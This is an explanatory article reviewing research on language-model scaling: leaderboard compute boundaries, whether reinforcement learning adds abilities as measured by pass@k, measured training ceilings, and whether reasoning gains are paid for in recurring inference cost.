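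| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Did the boundary hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.828 | Mostly, with an early rise |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 0.700 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 0.539 | No, it rose |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.424 | Yes |
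| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.535 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam questions | 0.563 | Yes |

On the four benchmarks where the boundary held, the share of newer models above it was within two percentage points of the 2% target, so at most about 4% exceeded it. This count can't detect a boundary that is too high, since even a line far above every model would be only two points off. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises distance in both directions, and its results were stable on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the sigmoid missed its target by 2.2 points in the next period, while a flat line that did not vary with compute missed by 3.6.

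Zhang and colleagues extended the check by a year with models they tested themselves. On most tasks, the best later scores still fell below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where models from new families scored above the old boundary. This happened mostly at high pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise among models with less.

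### What a boundary that moves at fixed compute implies

In mathematics, the best score reached with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute depended on the year, so compute alone did not set the boundary. The original claim therefore holds only for a given set of methods, and on some tasks the methods were changing quickly.

Post-training is an obvious possible explanation for the change. Zhang and colleagues found that base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A model reads most of its text during pretraining, so it probably acquires most of its knowledge then. It may need less additional text to learn to apply that knowledge to a mathematics problem.

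But the movement at fixed compute may come partly from compute that Zhang and colleagues didn't count. They included only the compute used to pretrain the base model, which leaves out reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning at test time. A small model may also learn from text written by a much larger one, whose training compute is left out too. Their graph therefore can't distinguish better methods from uncounted compute.

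The mathematics boundary moved at the high-compute end. If newer methods had simply replaced compute, models with little pretraining would have gained as well. This pattern suggests that the new methods worked best on top of a large amount of pretraining, in which case extra compute became more useful for mathematics over this period.

This evidence comes from models that people chose to build and publish, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Many are variants of the same few base models. Llama-3-8B alone accounts for more than 600 entries in the four periods, and the largest of the common base models have about 70 billion parameters. A family of models that almost nobody submitted could score well above the estimated boundary. Zhang and colleagues also looked at closed frontier models, whose scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, clearly rose with compute.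 Their scores on MATH Level 5 and a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition showed no such pattern.

Some models may also have trained on test questions. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' scores on AIME 2025 with their scores on an older test, MATH-500, and found no clear sign that models released after AIME 2025 did suspiciously well on it. But all 90 models came out after MATH-500, so the comparison can't rule out inflated scores on older math tests, including MATH Level 5.

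In the same study, three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models on the six benchmarks, but only one clearly rose with pretraining compute. This makes it harder to treat ability as a single quantity. Compute seems to raise a model's general level of ability, while differences between models at the same level depend on other things.

### Small models that beat large ones

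The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between scale and performance is breaking down. She made this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay opposing laws that use training compute to identify risky models, and developed it in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025).

As evidence, Hooker notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. (The number in each name is the parameter count in billions.) On the Open LLM Leaderboard, she also found a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters that scored below the best model under that size. She credits cleaner data and better training methods, such as instruction tuning and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. She doesn't deny that scale has worked, and calls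 it the "most de-risked tool" for finding new gains.

Her examples compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B saw about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama used about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. BLOOM trained on roughly 350 billion tokens, so despite its size it used about half as much compute as Llama-3 8B. Some of the apparent failure of scale therefore comes from training large models on too little text, the mistake that the Chinchilla results revealed.

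The leaderboard count also has a weakness. The best score among small models rises as people submit better ones, so more large models can fall below it even while the best large models stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's analysis and found the result depended on the test. On the older version of the leaderboard, which Hooker used, most benchmarks had little room left for improvement by the third of four periods, and extra compute brought little or no gain except on MMLU. On the newer version, small models had come close to the top in mathematics but not in knowledge.

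To measure this, they fitted another model that estimates the 0.98 quantile from a model's size and release date:

| Benchmark | Boundary for 13 billion parameters, earliest models | Boundary for 13 billion parameters, latest models | Effect of size, earliest | Effect of size, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The 0.94 for mathematics is compatible with the earlier 0.54 because the two estimates differ in method and data. The 0.94 is by model size and covers the latest models, while the 0.54 is by compute and uses data that was not split by date. A model with 13 billion parameters also isn't necessarily low-compute, since training it on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations.

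The effect of size grew on both benchmarks, which counts against the idea that scaling is dying. The columns for this effect show how strongly the boundary rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. If the logarithm is the natural one, going from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would raise the boundary from 0.52 to about 0.76 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 0.94 to 0.99 on MATH Level 5, where scores are already near the maximum. Small models therefore caught up in mathematics partly because the test could no longer measure what larger models could add.

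Hooker's pairs are better evidence against a lasting lead than against continued gains from added compute. Falcon 180B, for example, was soon overtaken by a much cheaper model. Evidence against continued gains would have to show that the best current methods no longer improve with more compute.

### A reported ceiling on knowledge

Marín (2025) argues more directly for a ceiling in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*. He tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20.4%, although loss on the questions fell by 31%. Accuracy on arithmetic, by contrast, rose from 2.4% to 31%. He concluded that scaling these models beyond one or two billion parameters brings very little benefit for knowledge-intensive uses.

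This seems to contradict the MMLU-Pro result, where larger models keep a clear advantage. Much of the difference comes from the models Marín tested. He ran the experiments in January 2024 on model families that were already old, and he warns that current systems are much more complex. If the largest of his models was trained on a few hundred billion tokens, its training took a few times 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ at which Zhang and colleagues report their boundary. Chinchilla, which was larger and trained on far more text, scored well above chance on MMLU as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also estimated no effect of size on MMLU-Pro for the earliest models in their data, so the two studies may agree about old models.

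Marín describes the task as knowledge retrieval, but the questions he sampled came from college mathematics, high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. Those subjects are closer to MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose fastest, than to a test of facts.

The scores seem to reflect trouble with the test format more than a limit on knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. A model that always picked the same letter would score the share of questions with that answer, whatever its size. If Marín measured the loss on the answer letter, the fall from 3.1 to 2.1 could come from larger models learning that a letter should come next, without learning which one. A model that split its probability equally among the four letters would have a loss of about 1.39.

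A second experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. Marín swapped attention patterns (the weights with which a model combines information from different parts of a text) between two OPT models. Before the swap, they scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, more than twice the supposed ceiling. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used only 16 questions. Marín leaves open whether the flat accuracy comes from the architecture or from how developers trained these particular models, and it is at most a ceiling for two old ways of building models.

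### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Researchers have also found inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow. In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues published a collection of such tasks. One task was to end a famous saying with an unusual word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to write "fonder".

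Many of these declines later reversed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that further scaling had overturned some of the findings. In a follow-up that year, Wei and colleagues tested 11 of the tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as the original models. On six tasks, scores fell with size and then recovered in the largest models. Scores rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four. A plausible reason is that medium-sized models learn an easy but wrong reading of the task, such as completing the familiar phrase, while larger models learn to follow the actual instruction.

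Lourie and colleagues found inverse scaling among the 46 tasks they re-examined in 2025, and *Small-Scale Experiments* still lists it among known irregularities in 2026. Data from Zhang and colleagues contain a milder version, in which base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, perhaps because their developers had used different data and methods. After post-training, the best scores rose with compute much more consistently.

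## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only bring out those the base model had?

Reinforcement learning is probably one reason the best mathematics scores rose even at fixed pretraining compute. It gives developers another way to apply compute to a model, but this might only make the model better at using abilities it already has.

In open models with up to 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning seems mainly to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. But after training, one model usually solved a problem it had failed in all 1,024 earlier attempts, and another never solved a problem it had previously solved more than a third of the time.

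### How a model learns from checked answers

The reinforcement learning in this dispute uses rewards that a program can check automatically. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one. For coding, it runs tests on the model's program. In GRPO, a common version of the method, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
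2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

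If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns only from its own attempts, which is why many researchers doubt that it can learn to do anything it couldn't already do.

### Why rare successes matter

Researchers study this question using pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, for large k. The average score on a single attempt, pass@1, isn't enough, because a model may be able to solve a problem but rarely take the right approach. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 0.5% chance of success at k = 1, but is almost certain to succeed at k = 1,024.

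Pass@1 can rise while pass@1024 falls. Suppose a test has only two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40.0% | 54.9% |

Training has almost quadrupled the score on a single attempt. But the trained model has nearly stopped using whatever approach solved problem B, so in this example the base model does better when both have 13 or more attempts (k ≥ 13).

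### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

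Coding tasks and problems with pictures gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training. The gap could also widen during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that a trained model's reasoning stays within the bounds of its base model. The base model could solve nearly all of the 30 AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions were much like those the base model tended to write. This second test covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

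By contrast, distillation from a stronger model produced a clear gain at every k. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model throughout. A network of that size could evidently learn more than its base version could do, so size did not limit the version trained by reinforcement learning.

### Objections to counting any success

Pass@k may reward luck, because a mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer, which a model can get right through bad reasoning. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time.

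To check whether base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain why base models catch up with trained ones. Coding results also suggest this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

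A more practical objection is that 1,024 attempts are useful only to someone who can pay for them and recognise the right answer. The boundary of ability depends on reliability, so raising a success rate from 20% to 80% extends it. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to test what a model can solve, not to measure its practical value. They also note that with enough attempts, even random text would contain every solution. The claim that an ability was "already in the base model" therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

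### Problems that never earn a reward

The training method may keep a model from learning to solve problems it always fails. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the problems a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities.

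More compute can help with this to some extent. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, increasing the group size from 16 attempts to 1,024 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 64%. Training on easier problems may also improve the odds on harder ones. Yue and colleagues tested a more modest increase, from 8 attempts per problem to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether far more training would change the result.

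ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, suggests that reinforcement learning can add abilities. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They also took measures to keep training stable, including controls on how varied the answers were. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that its base version lacked. The result challenges any general claim that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can do, though the model was very small and probably had more left to learn than a large one.

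To deal with the missing rewards, Cai and colleagues first let the model attempt each problem up to 256 times. They then picked ten problems that it rarely solved and ten just beyond its reach, and trained it briefly on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model. After that they applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and they repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

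This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can discover abilities unaided, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, as distillation does. But the method needed impressively little help, with only 20 problems per round.

The base model also affects which problems are out of reach. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the same problem can be impossible for one base model, useful for training another and trivial for a third. A base model with more pretraining should succeed at least occasionally on more of the hard problems, which would give reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. This may partly explain why the mathematics boundary rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining.

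### Gains and losses in the same model

The most detailed comparison is recent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. (The Gemma model had already had instruction tuning.) Training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem. They then collected 1,024 answers to every test question from the models before and after training. All figures are percentages:

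| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
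| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, pass@1 rose in all six comparisons and pass@1024 fell in five of them. That matches what Yue and colleagues saw, but many of the declines are tiny. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. Chance could easily produce that drop (p = 0.5) or Qwen's rise on AIME 2025. Qwen's fall on GPQA Diamond probably means even less, since the questions are multiple-choice and a model that guesses will eventually get nearly all of them right. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer could change how trained and base models compared.

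Some changes in a model's success rate on single problems are much too large to be chance. One CodeContests problem is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen's base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on a mixture that included 5,000 coding problems, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow, although its pass@1 on the whole benchmark rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

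The opposite happened on BoxNet, where a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma failed one of these tasks in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 of 1,024 afterwards, although the training covered only mathematics. Its earlier success rate was very probably below 0.3%, so training made success at least 250 times more likely. For a user, this is a new ability, even if the earlier model contained traces of it.

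This task was also unusual because it supplied 749 of the 1,011 correct answers Gemma gave on the 14 BoxNet tasks it had never solved before. On the 16 tasks it could already solve, Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct answers, so its pass@1 fell even though it solved more tasks at least once. The starting models also succeeded less often on BoxNet than on anything else. Cheng and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, found that large gains at high k tend to come on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds.

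### Changing how often a model uses each strategy

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether training had changed how Qwen solved problems. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks, collected 16 answers to each from the model before and after mathematics training, and used other language models to group the answers by strategy. For example, using algebra counted as a different strategy from searching through every case.

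The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is faster.

The 12.7% doesn't show that training gave the model new strategies. If a base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 answers will use it. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% is probably due to chance rather than training.

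Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that earned rewards more likely, and this preference spreads to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. In the limiting case of long training with very little penalty for drifting from the base model, only the strategies that training favours most remain. They keep the same proportions to one another as before. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new question becomes

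P(works and favoured) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the base model on that question.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on some questions and lower it on others without teaching it a new strategy. Suppose that on a new question a base model uses algebra 60% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and a symmetry argument 10%, and that training eliminates search but keeps the other two in the same proportion. Algebra then rises to 86% (60/70) and symmetry to 14% (10/70). The success rate rises from 10% to 14% if only symmetry solves the question, but falls from 30% to zero if only search does. Pass@1024, which measures whether a model solves a question at least once in 1,024 attempts, is most sensitive to questions with a success rate of around one in 1,024, because a small shift in strategy can decide whether any attempt succeeds.

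This explains the mixed results well, but it can't settle whether reinforcement learning creates strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies that each have some chance of being used from the start. That assumption is hard to disprove, since a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. Researchers can, however, measure how many attempts a model needs to show an ability, and training can change that number greatly.

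### What mathematics training does to other skills

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Cheng and colleagues tested the same two models on a range of tasks outside mathematics (scores in percent):

| Task | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools correctly (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
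| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Reasoning about plans (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Answering questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

The two models were trained on the same problems, but on several tasks one improved while the other got worse. Some of the decline looks more like a change in behavior than a loss of knowledge. In one test, Qwen's base model correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request, but then simulated further conversation and repeated the request, so the checker marked it wrong.

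Training on another model's solutions caused much more forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues trained the two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on ten of them. Both scored zero on HaluEval, where the answer is just yes or no, so they had probably stopped answering in the required form. But this training raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, compared with only 33.1% after reinforcement learning.

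Because of forgetting, a later version of a model may lack an ability that an earlier version had. The developer still has the earlier version's file, though, and can go back to it or use both versions.

### A ceiling belongs to a recipe

The pass@k studies test which problems a model can solve at all. Khatri and colleagues studied how far reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate, and what limits it. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and fitted a levelling-off curve to the results. They tested the fits by predicting the rest of a run from its early part. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

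The ceiling differed between recipes, and one change that raised it was more precise arithmetic. Separate programs write the answers and update the model, and small rounding differences cause them to calculate different probabilities for the same token. The update formula divides one program's probability by the other's, so these differences distort what the model learns. Calculating the final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a different update formula also raised it substantially.

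Many other choices mainly affected how fast the model improved, such as how the program averages over answers, scales the advantages and discourages overlong answers. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid its choices one at a time. Every version reached the same ceiling, within their error margin of 0.02, though most got there more slowly. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but it helped again on a larger model.

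A larger model raised the fitted ceiling by more than longer answers or larger batches did:

| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Within any one recipe, returns diminish quickly. According to the fitted formula, the standard run reaches 90% of its possible gain in about 8,000 GPU-hours and 99% in about 28,000. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else. The larger model, Scout, passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which suggests that some of these ceilings depend on pretraining.

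The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula fitted to the training curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to part of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, but the real curve was levelling off near 65%. Cheng and colleagues compared a levelling-off curve with a straight line, which gains the same number of points each time compute doubles and never flattens. The two often fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When the team extended training to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code showed signs of levelling off.

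A measured ceiling therefore applies only to a particular recipe, model and set of training problems, and is sometimes uncertain. For example, the curve fitted to Qwen's AIME 2024 scores during mathematics training levels off at 36%. With coding problems added, the fitted ceiling is 47%. The same base model scored 63% after learning from a larger model's solutions, so neither figure was a limit on what the network could learn.

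### How far the results reach

All of these models are small by the standards of leading developers, and most of the training runs were short. Cheng and colleagues used only a few thousand GPU-hours per run. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues matched the 100,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, though on newer chips and a far smaller model. DeepSeek's figure was only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

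Meta reported in its April 2026 announcement of the Muse Spark model that training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, according to a summary by Cheng and colleagues. The line can't continue forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and the early part of a curve that levels off can look just as straight. Scores on new problems may also rise more slowly than scores on training problems. Even if the line did continue for a long time, each equal gain would take more compute than the last, as in pretraining. Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly for this kind of reason.

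## Is ability bought with inference compute kept or only rented?

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. Users in effect rent any ability that depends on this work, because it takes compute every time they use the model.

Much of the improvement in the first reasoning models was rented, in that it required extra inference compute each time the model was used. But the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, so results that were expensive at first soon became cheap. Meanwhile, the best scores at any given time have become more expensive to reach.

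### Paying once or at every use

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer, or by making several attempts and having a test program, a vote or another model pick one. It can also work as an agent, writing something, running it, reading the result and revising it, sometimes for hours.

Long agent runs are expensive partly because the model keeps rereading earlier text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of a set of coding runs. At low thinking effort, about 90% of the tokens were earlier text that the model reread from a cache, and 3.6% were newly written. The newly written tokens still made up 54% of the cost because each one is priced much higher.

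All users share the cost of training, so the cost per use falls as usage grows. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on extra training and people then use the model ten billion times. The improvement costs half a cent per use. Getting the same improvement from longer reasoning at 5 cents per use would cost $500 million, and every further use would cost another 5 cents.

Training and inference costs are not fully separate. A developer who spends the training budget on a larger network also raises the cost of every token it generates, since each token involves more parameters.

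### Ord's case that most of the gain is rented

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long reasoning useful, and that developers will soon be unable to afford much more of this training. Ord had already tried to separate the two effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, assuming that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

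His method was to plot the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and then see how far below that line the older model fell. The gap is the gain at equal length, which he credited to reinforcement learning. The rest came from letting the new model write far more, up to about 30 times as much on one of the benchmarks. Gains are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
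|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed how the two are related. They show which gain has a running cost, but not what caused the improvement. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the gains in both columns required training, though a user still has to pay for the tokens to get the larger one.

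Ord also claims that matching a gain from inference compute takes a much larger increase in reinforcement learning compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, one against training compute and one against inference compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

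The rounded scores alone would give a factor of slightly over 4,000. A later OpenAI chart fits his figure better. In it, scores rise from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 1,000-fold over o1's training and a further tenfold over o3's.

Developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning because they had been spending very little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord therefore expects most future gains from this approach to require more reasoning tokens, which make every use more expensive.

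### Epoch's reply

The most direct response is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It accepts that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more is often cheaper than adding reinforcement learning. It also accepts that harder tasks tend to need more steps, which someone has to pay for. But it argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would have solved before. The pass@k studies of small models don't support a claim that strong.

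Epoch AI doubts Ord's factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better methods can also change the slope. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, each multiplication of compute raised performance more than twice as much with an improved recipe as with GRPO. If that held for models like o3, the factor would shrink to about 100, and reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference.

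That condition may well not hold. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and Khatri and colleagues found that many changes to the training recipe help a model reach the same ceiling faster without raising it. Performance that rises steeply at first may therefore level off sooner. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, so the early charts probably understate how efficient it can be.

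Epoch's better argument is that reaching a given score gets cheaper over time. Its example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold, not nearly ninefold like the token count. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

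The cost of achieving a given result falls as smaller models match older, larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips and serving software improve. Ord examined how the cost of METR's tasks rose as time horizons grew, but he looked only at models that led the field when they came out. Epoch AI points out that this leaves out how much cheaper the same results become afterwards.

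### Larger tasks or more effort

Inference costs can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes comparing the AI's cost for a task with what a person would charge. If the AI's cost rises but stays at the same fraction of the human cost, the model is just completing larger tasks. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. Such gains can't go on for long, because the AI eventually costs more than the person.

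Redwood expects a model's costs to grow in line with task length up to some point, and much faster beyond it. For tasks with easily checked answers, it suggests that eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can manage. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model costs $5 for each hour of human work it replaces, up to ten hours. After that, Redwood's factor of eight applies:

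| Length of task for a person | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $400 | 20% |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $3,200 | 80% |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $25,600 | 320% |

The tenfold increase in cost from the first row to the second is not a concern, but the later increases are, because the AI costs more than three times as much as the person for an 80-hour task. If a new model extended the cheap range to 80 hours, that task would cost $400 instead of $25,600. The user would then pay eight times as much as for the ten-hour task and get eight times as much work.

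Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this healthier kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since Redwood's graphs use invented data. It also doesn't refute Ord's breakdown of Claude's scores. The MATH Level 5 questions did not get longer between the two models, so the extra tokens were extra effort on the same task. Redwood's point applies much better to METR's time horizons, where the tasks do get longer.

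### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, so using more tokens could offset a lower price per token. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that, among models offering the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The trend looked similar on a benchmark of real software problems, but it was much less certain because there were only 21 data points.

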